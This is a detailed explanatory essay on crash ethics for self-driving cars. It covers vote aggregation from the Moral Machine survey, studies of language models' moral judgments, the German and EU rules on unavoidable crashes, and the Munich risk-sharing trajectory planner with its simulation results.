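Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of voters live in country A and give each young person spared a weight of +2, while 20% live in country B and give a weight of −1. The pooled weight is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = +1.4. A car that uses this weight and must hit either a young person or an old one will spare the young person in both countries, against the preference of B's voters. Counting each country equally would lower the weight to +0.5, but the car would still spare the young person in B.

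B's votes do matter when two preferences conflict. Suppose voters in both countries also give each life a weight of +1.7, and a car must hit either one child or two pensioners.

| Rule | Utility of sparing the child | Utility of sparing the pensioners | The car spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.7 + 2 = 3.7 | 3.4 | the child |
| B alone | 1.7 − 1 = 0.7 | 3.4 | the pensioners |
| Pooled | 1.7 + 1.4 = 3.1 | 3.4 | the pensioners |

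Here the pooled rule overrules A, even though the 80% of voters who would spare the child would win any ordinary vote. An average depends on the size of the weights as well as the number of people who hold them. Because the model assumes the same amount of noise in every player's answers, a large weight mostly means that the player answered consistently. People who always favour the young therefore pull the average further than people who usually do, whether or not they care more.

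One rule per country, the obvious alternative, would still overrule minorities within each country. Suppose A's +2 is the average of 90% of its voters at +2.5 and 10% at −2.5, and B's −1 is the average of 75% at −2 and 25% at +2. The pooled rule, which favours the young, overrules 8% of all voters in A and 15% in B, or 23% altogether. With separate rules, the 8% in A are still overruled, but in B only those who favour the young are, and they make up 5% of all voters, so the total falls to 13%. Smaller regions might lower it further, but a crash involves several people at once, so a car cannot follow a different rule for each of them.

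No real country in the Moral Machine ranking is like B. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, all 117 favoured the young, the larger group and people of higher status on balance. Pooling real countries would therefore change decisions mainly in cases where these preferences conflict, like that of the child and the two pensioners. People whom a pooled rule overrules on age alone are a minority within each country, so national rules would do little for them. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising voters with several models instead of one, which could keep such minorities represented. But their theorem would no longer apply, so someone would have to choose a voting rule.

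### A medical test with kidneys

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried a related method in medicine. A kidney exchange serves patients who each have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Software looks for swaps in which two patients receive kidneys from each other's donors. Most exchanges already give some matches extra weight, and committees often set those weights ad hoc.

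The researchers first asked 100 online workers which patient attributes a policy should and should not consider. The most popular were age (80 for, 10 against), health-related behaviour (53 to 5) and other aspects of health (44 to 9). The question gave age as an example, which probably raised its total. Another 289 workers then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

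A standard statistical model turned these choices into a score for each patient. If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that a worker picks the first with probability *p* / (*p* + *q*). The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer scored 0.003.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions that reach this number, it then chooses the one with the highest total score, so favouring some patients never reduces the number of transplants.

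In 20 simulations of five years each, the exchange matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. All eight kinds of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them the highest-scoring kind was matched nearly twice as often as the lowest. The patients whose chances fell were 70-year-olds who had drunk heavily, had had skin cancer, or both. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. For everyone else, kidneys were plentiful enough that the tie-breaking hardly mattered.

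The exact scores made little difference. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced scores from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the results were almost identical. This partly answers a criticism from Noothigattu and colleagues, who point out that a 90% preference for a young patient over an old one does not necessarily make the young patient's transplant worth nine times as much. A ranking is nearly enough for breaking ties. But a car that weighs age against the number of lives needs to use how much more one life counts than another, as the child and the two pensioners show, and that is much harder to learn from a survey.

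### Testing preferences before counting them

The workers ranked heavy drinkers below patients with past cancer. They may have blamed the drinkers for their illness, and they had no medical advice about either group's prospects. The most serious problem with counting votes is that the voters may be prejudiced or may not have thought about the question. Averaging can cancel random mistakes, but it preserves any mistake that most voters share.

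Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) press this objection in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They cite smaller studies of similar dilemmas, which found that many people favoured their compatriots and some discriminated by race, class or disability. They think policymakers should ignore a preference for one's own ethnic group, however many people hold it.

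They also reject the opposite view, that public preferences should be ignored. Ethical theories contradict one another and rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who have their own biases. Policies in a democracy also need some basis in what the public wants.

Their proposal adapts reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Policymakers first collect public preferences, through surveys and, where possible, small-group deliberation. They discard answers that come from prejudice or depend on a question's wording, and compare the rest with several ethical theories. If all or most of the theories reject a preference, it has no influence on policy. If the theories conflict, public opinion counts for more.

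Savulescu and colleagues try this on four preferences, using three ethical theories. Utilitarianism favors whatever produces the greatest total well-being. Contractualism favors the rules people would choose if they did not know who they would be. On a Kantian view, it is wrong to sacrifice some people's rights for the good of others.

| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
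|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | for | for | against | strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | for | for, if the age gap is large | against | perhaps count large gaps only |
| Women over men | against | against | against | reject |
| Non-disabled over disabled people | depends on the effect on well-being | perhaps, if the disability is very severe | against | needs more evidence |

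The method works well for sex, where all three theories agree. It helps less with age, the case that most needs settling. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready procedure for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject, so much depends on which theories policymakers consult. They also screened the data too leniently. They judged the game's results robust, partly because the sample was so large and partly because pictures and written descriptions produced the same answers. But a large sample does not correct for the fact that the players volunteered, and Bigman and Gray had already shown how much the answers change when people can ask for equal treatment.

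Freedman and colleagues had built a simple version of this test into their survey. They first asked which attributes were acceptable to consider, and only then asked people to choose between patients, which kept race out of the comparisons.

### Language models in place of voters

A designer could also skip the survey and ask a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing. Several teams have tested whether models' answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas match people's answers.

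The largest comparison is *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology published in January 2026. It covers 75 model versions, from 270 million to a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Each answered 10,000 dilemmas, except those that reason at length before answering, which answered 5,000. The distance between a model's AMCEs and the human ones is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences.

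Larger models were closer to people. The distance was proportional to size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length were also closer, especially the small ones. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but nearly all the models tested came out in 2024 or 2025. An earlier study that Takemoto co-wrote in 2025 found the same trend with fewer models.

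This study compares models with the average of all the game's players, who were mostly Western. Matching that average does not settle whose values a model follows, for the same reason that pooling votes does not. In the two-country example, a model with a youth weight of exactly +1.4 would get a perfect score because its distance from the pooled average is zero. But it would be 0.6 from A and 2.4 from B, and its choices would go against B's preference.

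A model that agrees with the majority can still leave out the minority's preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that larger models tend to have exaggerated versions of human preferences and apply them almost every time. If three-quarters of people would spare the young, a model that always does so never reflects the preferences of the other quarter.

Comparisons with individual countries are less encouraging than the global one. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models, now old, in 107 languages and found that few matched human preferences well overall, although the models did about as well in minor languages as in major ones. The 2026 audit of social robots asked whom to help first, for instance three care-home residents or one, rather than whom to spare. Its four models tracked the differences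 between countries almost twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. They often chose the larger group so rigidly that the differences between countries disappeared from their answers.

Telling a model about a country does not reliably fix this. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared seven models' answers with those of people in 20 countries. Adding a description of a country's values to one model's prompt changed almost nothing. They did better by having each model answer as four imaginary residents, based on the World Values Survey, and combining the answers. This brought six of the models 10% to 24% closer to people's answers, and the smallest model 3% closer. But when they gave two models the profile of the wrong country, the results got only slightly worse, so much of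 the improvement had little to do with the particular country.

A developer can also change a model's answers without consulting voters. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on economic games. One learned to pursue its own interest, and the other to balance that against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both then approved of cars that save the most lives, but only the self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it.

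### From prototype to use

Neither team reports putting its system into use. Noothigattu and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept. Freedman and colleagues tested theirs only in simulation and advise against using its weights for real patients without involving doctors, donors, patients and policymakers.

A related project by some of Noothigattu's team came closest to practical use. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food on to organisations such as food pantries. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff voted, many of them comparing up to 100 pairs of options. Unlike most Moral Machine players, these voters knew the work and would be affected by the result. The resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

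## The German and EU rules for unavoidable crashes

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of Germany's automobile club and its federation of consumer organisations. No group for pedestrians or cyclists had a seat. The members held five full meetings, questioned outside experts and took test drives in experimental cars. The procedure they describe in their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), did not include a public survey or consultation.

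The report contains 20 rules, none of them binding. The German parliament turned some of them into law in 2021, and the European Union adopted similar rules a year later.

### The 2017 ethics code

The code is meant first to keep cars out of dilemmas. Under Rule 5, cars should drive defensively, have good sensors and brakes and, if necessary, be limited in where they may drive. Rules 7 to 9 cover the crashes that happen anyway.

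Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The Ethics Commission knew that following this rule could cause wider harm. A car that hits a road tanker to avoid a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and damage to a power line might black out a city. The Commission kept the simple rule because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most cases.

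Rule 8 states that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. German lawyers had discussed such choices long before self-driving cars. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train into a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. But the legal scholar Kirchmair (2023) points out in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that Welzel was asking whether to punish one person afterwards, and that a court excusing the official would not make that choice a good rule for every car.

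Rule 9 has four parts:

- A car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- It may not set victims off against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The second and third parts conflict when a car can hit fewer people by swerving. The fourth depends on who counts as uninvolved. A passenger is clearly involved and someone sitting outside a café clearly isn't, but it is unclear from the rule whether a cyclist on the same road is involved.

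The rule against sacrificing uninvolved people is also hard to reconcile with a case in the Ethics Commission's report, in which a car on a hillside road must either hit several children or drive over a cliff. The Commission argues that nobody may require car users to give up their own lives. But if the children are uninvolved, the passenger may not sacrifice them either, and the car has no third option.

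### Human dignity and the number of victims

The ban on offsetting one life against another comes from the first article of Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. In 2006 the constitutional court applied this article to a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane to protect people on the ground. The court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments.

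The number of people on the ground did not affect that reasoning. If using a person as an instrument is wrong in itself, it is still wrong when five people benefit instead of one. According to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars therefore read the constitution as strictly forbidding anyone to weigh lives by number. On this view, a law requiring cars to steer into one bystander to save five people would authorise in advance the killing of an innocent person.

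However, the Ethics Commission also saw an argument on the other side, because nobody knows who the victims will be when an engineer writes the program. Suppose one of six people will be standing at the side of a road and the other five in front of a car that can't stop, but none of them knows who will be where. Each has a five in six chance of dying if the car stays on course and a one in six chance if it swerves, so all six have reason to prefer the swerve, including the person it will kill. The commission's report compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be harmed.

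The comparison works only if the program lowers everyone's risk equally, and the report makes this a condition. But road users don't end up alone or in a group at random. A rule that favours larger groups can only make someone who always walks alone less safe, while a child who walks to school with the class mostly gains from it.

The Ethics Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It saw a possible exception when everyone concerned is already in danger, as in the example of the mother and child in the car's path, where swerving into one of them kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. The members thought it reasonable to ask for the fewest deaths in such cases, but they could not fully agree and called for more research.

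### What became law

The German Act on Autonomous Driving came into force in July 2021. It allows driverless vehicles in approved areas, supervised by a human who can switch them off remotely. Section 1e, which the act added to the Road Traffic Act, requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

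Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another and the protection of uninvolved people. A decree of June 2022 partly restored that protection by barring cars from ranking the lives of people outside them below those of their occupants. A Mercedes representative had earlier announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first.

The EU's version is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The next clause, on people outside the car, is almost the same as the German rule.

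| Rule | German code, 2017 | German Act, 2021 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life has the highest priority | yes | yes | yes |
| No weighing by personal characteristics | yes | yes | yes |
| No setting off victims against one another | yes | no rule | no rule |
| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | yes | no rule | no rule |
| People outside the car rank no lower than those inside | only if uninvolved | added by the 2022 decree | yes |

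These clauses are still in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the annex that contains them unchanged. Manufacturers using the EU's special scheme for driverless vehicles had been able to register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The amendment's main effect was to lift this limit, but only for cars that park themselves, at no more than 30 km/h. Mass production is therefore starting with the vehicles least likely to face a choice between lives. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its own regulation on automated driving in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules.

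*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide for manufacturers and approval authorities, offers no guidance on the regulation's clauses on unavoidable crashes.

### Three test cases

If a car can't avoid hitting either a child or an old person, the law forbids it to choose between them by age. The manufacturer still has to pick an impartial rule, such as staying on course or choosing at random.

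The ban also covers only the weights in the decision rule. Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, notes in *Enter Technico* that current systems cannot reliably recognise age, sex or social status, and that sensors detect small people, such as children, less easily. A car might therefore hit children more often than adults even if its cost function ignores age.

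The EU regulation takes some account of age. For automated parking, it requires special attention to avoiding collisions with children and prams. This need not contradict the ban, because slowing down near a child doesn't shift the danger to someone else. But if the car steers away from the child and towards an old man, it becomes hard to meet this requirement without breaking the ban.

Neither the German Act nor the EU regulation has an explicit rule on whether a car may steer into one person to save five. A manufacturer could read the German Act's duty to "reduce harm" as an instruction to save the five, or it could follow the constitutional court and refuse to steer into the one. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, think the Act probably follows the court, but they want the legislature to state this clearly. Lütge was a member of the Ethics Commission.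 The EU regulation requires cars to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, which Kirchmair thinks could be read either way.

The manufacturer therefore has to make this choice, at least until a court or parliament does. Kriebitz and colleagues object that companies lack the moral legitimacy to make it.

**A jaywalker and a law-abiding pedestrian.** Whether the Act lets a car treat these two people differently depends on whether crossing illegally is a personal characteristic, a term the Act does not define. Kriebitz and colleagues doubt that it is comparable to age, sex or ethnicity. Crossing on red is an action rather than a trait. Hölzer points out that 53.1% of respondents in Bigman and Gray's second survey wanted to spare the person who obeyed the rules, even though they could have chosen equal treatment.

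But people's conduct can depend on their characteristics. Small children run into the road because of their age, and some people with dementia no longer understand the signals. A car that gave less weight to anyone crossing illegally would often give less weight to them, even without using their age or mental condition. The law does not settle the matter, so the manufacturer makes this choice too.

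### One death in ten million hours

The EU regulation contains another value judgement in a footnote. A manufacturer must show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more overall risk than a vehicle with a human driver in a comparable service. The footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would run for 36.5 million hours a year. At the indicative rate, it would cause three or four deaths a year.

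The European Commission based the figure on current accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Accident records show how many people die now, but not whether a new technology should be allowed to kill as many. Someone who thinks machines should meet a stricter safety standard than human drivers could accept the data and still ask for a figure ten times lower.

Counting deaths per hour is also a choice, and it is more lenient on slow vehicles than counting them per kilometre. In ten million hours, a shuttle that averages 20 km/h covers 200 million kilometres, while a truck that averages 80 km/h covers 800 million. With one death each, both meet the criterion, but the shuttle has caused four times as many deaths per kilometre.

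The total also does not show who dies. A manufacturer could meet the required total with a car that is safer for its passengers than an ordinary car but more dangerous to cyclists. Hölzer warns that fewer accidents overall may hide this kind of shift. The clause against ranking outsiders below passengers applies to emergencies, so it may not catch a shift that builds up over years of ordinary driving.

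Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the figure is only an example and that manufacturers define their own criterion, which they must justify to the approval authority. A manufacturer may count deaths per kilometre or per trip, and it chooses the service for comparison, such as taxis for a robotaxi or buses for a shuttle. The guide suggests that manufacturers could aim for a stricter figure where accident data are poor. The company seeking approval therefore makes much of the value judgement, though the authority can reject its reasoning.

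The figure also makes the refusal to count lives look less absolute. The Ethics Commission would allow self-driving cars only if they cause less harm than human drivers, which requires comparing totals. Some of the people the cars kill would have survived with human drivers, but the lower total makes up for their deaths. The German position is consistent only if counting is acceptable while the victims are unknown and unacceptable once the car can detect them. That distinction is defensible, but programmers also write the crash program before anyone knows the victims.

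### Rights, polls and the larger group

Defenders of the rules hold that rights should not depend on opinion polls. If most people wanted cars to spare the rich, a ban on weighing status would be more necessary. Age is the difficult case, and Savulescu and colleagues had no procedure for settling a conflict between ethical theories about it. In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair propose using human rights as a tie-breaker. Since most legal systems ban age discrimination, they conclude that cars should ignore age.

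Hölzer replies that this may add little to the moral argument, because Kantian theory already forbids such distinctions. The tie-breaker still has a separate advantage, because governments have agreed to human rights treaties, while philosophers have not agreed on Kant. It is less useful for deciding whether a car should steer into one person to save five. The German reading of dignity counts against doing so, while the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights may count in favour.

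Kirchmair uses that duty to criticise the German Act. Kirchmair argues that the Convention neither requires nor forbids cars to save the larger group, but that more people will die if the state forbids it, and companies will decide if the state sets no rule. Choosing at random would also lead to more deaths over time. Kirchmair adds that the law already takes numbers into account elsewhere, for example by treating genocide differently from murder.

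Kirchmair also thinks the comparison with the hijacked plane is weaker than it looks. Shooting down a plane kills everyone on board, whereas swerving a car usually only makes it more likely that somebody will be hurt. This is a good reason not to apply the 2006 judgment to every change of course. It is less convincing when the car will almost certainly kill the person it steers into. In that case, Kirchmair's suggestion that the car might still save the larger group also depends on the argument about unknown victims.

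Critics also appeal to public opinion, but the evidence is mixed. The Moral Machine's players favoured the young, but most people in Bigman and Gray's second survey wanted cars to ignore age. According to Paulo and Kirchmair's book, 81.6% of people in the same survey wanted to save as many lives as possible even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and believes that the book reverses the figures, and that 81.6% chose equal treatment while 17.9% chose to save more lives. If so, the German refusal to count lives may be closer to public opinion than its critics think.

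In 2020, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission also declined to prescribe answers to dilemmas and recommended involving the public. In the United States, Kirchmair found no rule on such dilemmas at either federal or state level. Arizona's 2021 law requires a car to reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash if its driving system fails, but it does not specify whom the car should protect if a crash is unavoidable. Unlike a German manufacturer, an American one could therefore weigh age without breaking a rule written for such crashes. Both are largely free to choose how to weigh the number of people at risk.

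Hölzer would make braking the default in every crash. A car that swerves may hit someone it has not detected or lose control on a different surface. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping already allows evasive action only if it is at least as safe as braking and causes no collision with anyone else in the car's predicted path. A car that brakes in its lane doesn't need to know anyone's age or count people, but braking can still mean that more people are hit. If five people are in front of the car and one is standing at the side, a car that can only brake will hit the five, although at a lower speed.

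## A trajectory planner that shares out risk

A rule for unavoidable crashes rarely applies, but a car shifts risk between people whenever it drives, for example by moving away from a truck and closer to a cyclist. Staying midway between the two also divides the risk, even if nobody chose that division.

Customers prefer cars that protect them, so manufacturers have a reason to favour passengers. In the doctoral thesis *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Technical University of Munich), Geisslinger (2024) warns that collisions between trucks and self-driving cars might then decline faster than other accidents.

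*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) describes a planner that makes this division explicit.

### From a path to a risk for each person

Ten times a second, the planner goes through four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk to each road user on each path.
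2. It sorts the paths into four levels: those the car cannot physically drive, those that lead into a collision, those that exceed a cap on acceptable risk, and valid ones.
3. It scores the paths in the best level available with a cost function.
4. It picks the path with the lowest cost.

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users are likely to be, with a margin of uncertainty around each position. The planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability that each road user will collide with the car.

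Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a crash changes a person's speed. If a road user of mass m collides with one of mass M, the change is

Δv = M / (m + M) × (speed at which the two collide).

Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kg hits a stationary cyclist at 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. If the car hits a stationary 15-tonne truck instead, the car's speed changes by 9.1 metres per second.

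The planner then converts this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b × Δv − c)).

The team estimated a, b and c from American crash records, so that H is the probability of a serious injury. The number c depends on which side of a vehicle is hit, and pedestrians and cyclists have their own curve because nothing protects them. The planner does not use age or sex, in keeping with the German and EU ban on weighing personal characteristics. As a result, it underestimates the danger to frail people, who suffer more from the same impact.

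### Four principles in one cost function

For n road users with risks R₁ to Rₙ, the planner calculates four quantities:

- **Total risk (T)** is the sum of all the risks divided by n.
- **Inequality (E)** is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- **Worst harm (M)** is the largest harm anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ (gamma) of at least 1.
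- **Responsibility (D)** is the sum of r × R for all road users, divided by n. Each person's r lies between 0 and just under 1, and is higher the more that person is to blame for the danger.

The cost of the risk on a path is then

w₁ × T + w₂ × E + w₃ × M − w₁ × D.

On a valid path, the planner adds costs for delay and discomfort. If every path is dangerous, it considers only risk.

Geisslinger combines the principles because each one can give strange results alone. Minimising total risk would favour a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to one person over a 50% chance of harm to two people, if the harm to each were 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 1. Equality would favour certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one, because the two would be equally badly off. The worst-harm principle, which comes from John Rawls's theory of justice, ignores probability.

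The figures in this example are invented and much higher than those in ordinary traffic. A car comes up behind a cyclist, with a truck following closely. The car can overtake at once, or brake hard and risk the truck running into it.

| | Overtake | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 10% × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 |
| Car's passenger | 10% × 0.1 = 0.01 | 50% × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Truck driver | 0 | 50% × 0.1 = 0.05 |
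| Total risk, divided by 3 | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.053 | 0.133 |
| Worst harm | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Total risk and equality both favour overtaking. The worst-harm principle favours braking, because the cyclist could suffer twice as much harm as anyone would if the truck hit the car. The decision therefore depends on the weight given to each principle.

If the cyclist had broken a traffic rule, responsibility would favour overtaking even more. An r of 0.5 would halve the weight of the cyclist's risk in the total but leave it unchanged in the other two terms. This partly answers a question that German law leaves open, whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from a law-abiding pedestrian. The planner also gives drivers of motor vehicles a small r however they drive, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. The team has not settled how large r should be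 for any particular offence.

The formula in a 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues does not divide D by n. With three road users, any r above one third would therefore turn a person's risk into a benefit in the sum, and the car could favour a trajectory that endangers a rule-breaker. The thesis adds the division to rule this out.

### Where the weights came from

Geisslinger and colleagues recommended no weights for their 2023 planner. They tested it with equal weights and wrote that the weights used in practice should come from a social consensus among all road users. Geisslinger then tried to find some with an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment.

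Each of its nine questions offers two ways of dividing risk between two people, and participants don't know which of the two they would be. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the second person no risk. Option B gives the first a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1. Both options have a total risk of 0.48. B divides it more equally, but A has the lower worst harm, so anyone who chooses A gives more weight to the worst harm than to equality. Together, the nine answers narrow down a person's three weights.

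The survey had 273 participants, and Geisslinger excluded those who answered any question in under two seconds. The remaining 247 gave total risk an average weight of 0.53, equality 0.12 and worst harm 0.35. For 80.6% of these participants, some combination of the three principles could explain all nine answers, compared with about 7% if they had clicked at random. The principles therefore seem to describe how these people thought. But most of them were German, 80% were men, and the largest age group was 20 to 30. They also disagreed widely, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus.

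With these weights and γ set to 1, the weighted total in the example is 0.30 for overtaking and 0.20 for braking, so the car chooses the lower total and brakes. But the engineers use γ to shrink the worst-harm term, which would otherwise far outweigh the others because collision probabilities in real traffic are tiny. If γ is 12, the total is 0.046 for overtaking and 0.060 for braking, so the car overtakes. The survey questions in effect set γ to 1. An engineer who raises it can cancel much of the priority that participants gave to the worst-off, without changing the weight of 0.35.

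### What happened in simulation

The team ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recorded from real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a standard planner that ignores risk and a selfish one that considers only the risk to its own car. Responsibility played no part, because the other road users followed fixed paths and could not react.

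The 2023 paper found that, with equal weights, the risk to pedestrians and cyclists was much lower than with the selfish planner, while the risk to the car's occupants was similar. The thesis repeats the test with the survey's weights and reports the total harm from all simulated collisions, where 1.5 corresponds to about one and a half serious injuries.

| Planner | Car's occupants | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
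|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% and increased harm to the car's occupants by 6%. Total harm fell by only 2%, so the combined planner mainly shifted harm from one group to another. Some of it shifted to people in other vehicles, whose harm rose from 3.16 to 4.23 (calculated by subtracting the figures for pedestrians and cyclists from those for everyone except the car's occupants).

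Most of the benefit seems to come from counting everyone's risk at all. A planner that only minimised total risk did slightly better overall than the combined one and almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists. A planner that used only the worst-harm principle, which is meant to protect the worst-off, caused more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did. This is probably because it avoids severe but very unlikely crashes by accepting more likely ones.

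These results are weak evidence of how many people would be hurt on real roads. The scenarios were so hard that the winning programs in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved at most half of them, and there were few accidents to compare. Vehicles in the simulation also keep driving whatever happens around them, so one may slowly run into the back of a stopped car. The university's press office announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023), but the thesis still describes this as future work.

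Geisslinger also found that the selfish and combined planners usually chose almost the same path in any one scenario. The difference became clear only over many scenarios, so an inspector could ride all day in a car that uses the selfish planner without noticing anything wrong.

### The cap on acceptable risk

Unlike the weights, the cap rules out some paths before the car compares costs. In one simulation, a car is stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a cap, the car overtakes because its cost function trades safety against speed. With a cap of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, even though it has no programmed rule about overtaking.

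This limit is far more lenient than the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, though the figures look similar, because it applies to a single two-second path and to serious injuries. An hour contains 1,800 such periods, so someone kept at exactly this risk would be seriously injured about once every 5,600 hours. Most driving is well below the cap, so the real rate would be much lower, but a regulator would need to know which unit a manufacturer was using.

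*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023) reports that lower caps can reduce risk in the same 2,000 scenarios. In the thesis, adding a cap of 10⁻⁵ to the combined planner lowered total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. Tightening the cap to 10⁻⁶ raised harm to 12.73, which Geisslinger attributes to the other vehicles' inability to react. The cap hardly changed how harm was divided between groups, so a government that wants to protect cyclists in particular would also have to adjust the weights.

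### Other perspectives and conflicting values

The Munich planner assesses the road only from its own car's point of view, using the car's planned path, which a cyclist doesn't know. When the planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* took other road users' point of view, the risk to them generally differed from the risk to the car. The car also drove more cautiously when other people would find its next move hard to predict. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) instead evaluates paths by how well they fit human reasons.

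Astrid Rakow of the German Aerospace Center and four colleagues propose what they call conflict-sensitive design in *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2025). In their opening example, a dog runs in front of a car, which can swerve towards an oncoming car that may make room, hit the roadside barrier, or hit the dog. They want designers to collect such conflicts before a car goes on sale and decide which values should take priority in each.

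Their method extends the operational design domain, the list of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which a car may drive itself, by adding an order of priorities for each situation. Safety might always come before comfort, while punctuality might come before saving energy on a trip to an important meeting but not on a leisure trip. If neither value clearly comes first, the passenger or the company that runs the fleet can decide.

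This approach suits slow choices, such as which route to take. It would not help with the dog, because no passenger can answer in a fraction of a second. It is most useful for making designers write down priorities that would otherwise stay hidden in the software.

### What a country or city could set

In the Munich planner, a government could adjust at least five things:

- the weights on total risk, equality and worst harm
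- the power γ
- the value of r for each kind of offence
- the cap on acceptable risk
- the weight on risk compared with delay and comfort

These settings are technically easy to change. In TUMFTM's open-source *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* code, one word in a command switches between the combined, selfish and standard settings. A city could require a stricter cap near schools, and a country with many cyclists could put more weight on equality, which protected cyclists best in the simulation. But equality alone raised total harm by a third compared with the combined planner, so the public should see the figures for both cyclist harm and total harm before choosing.

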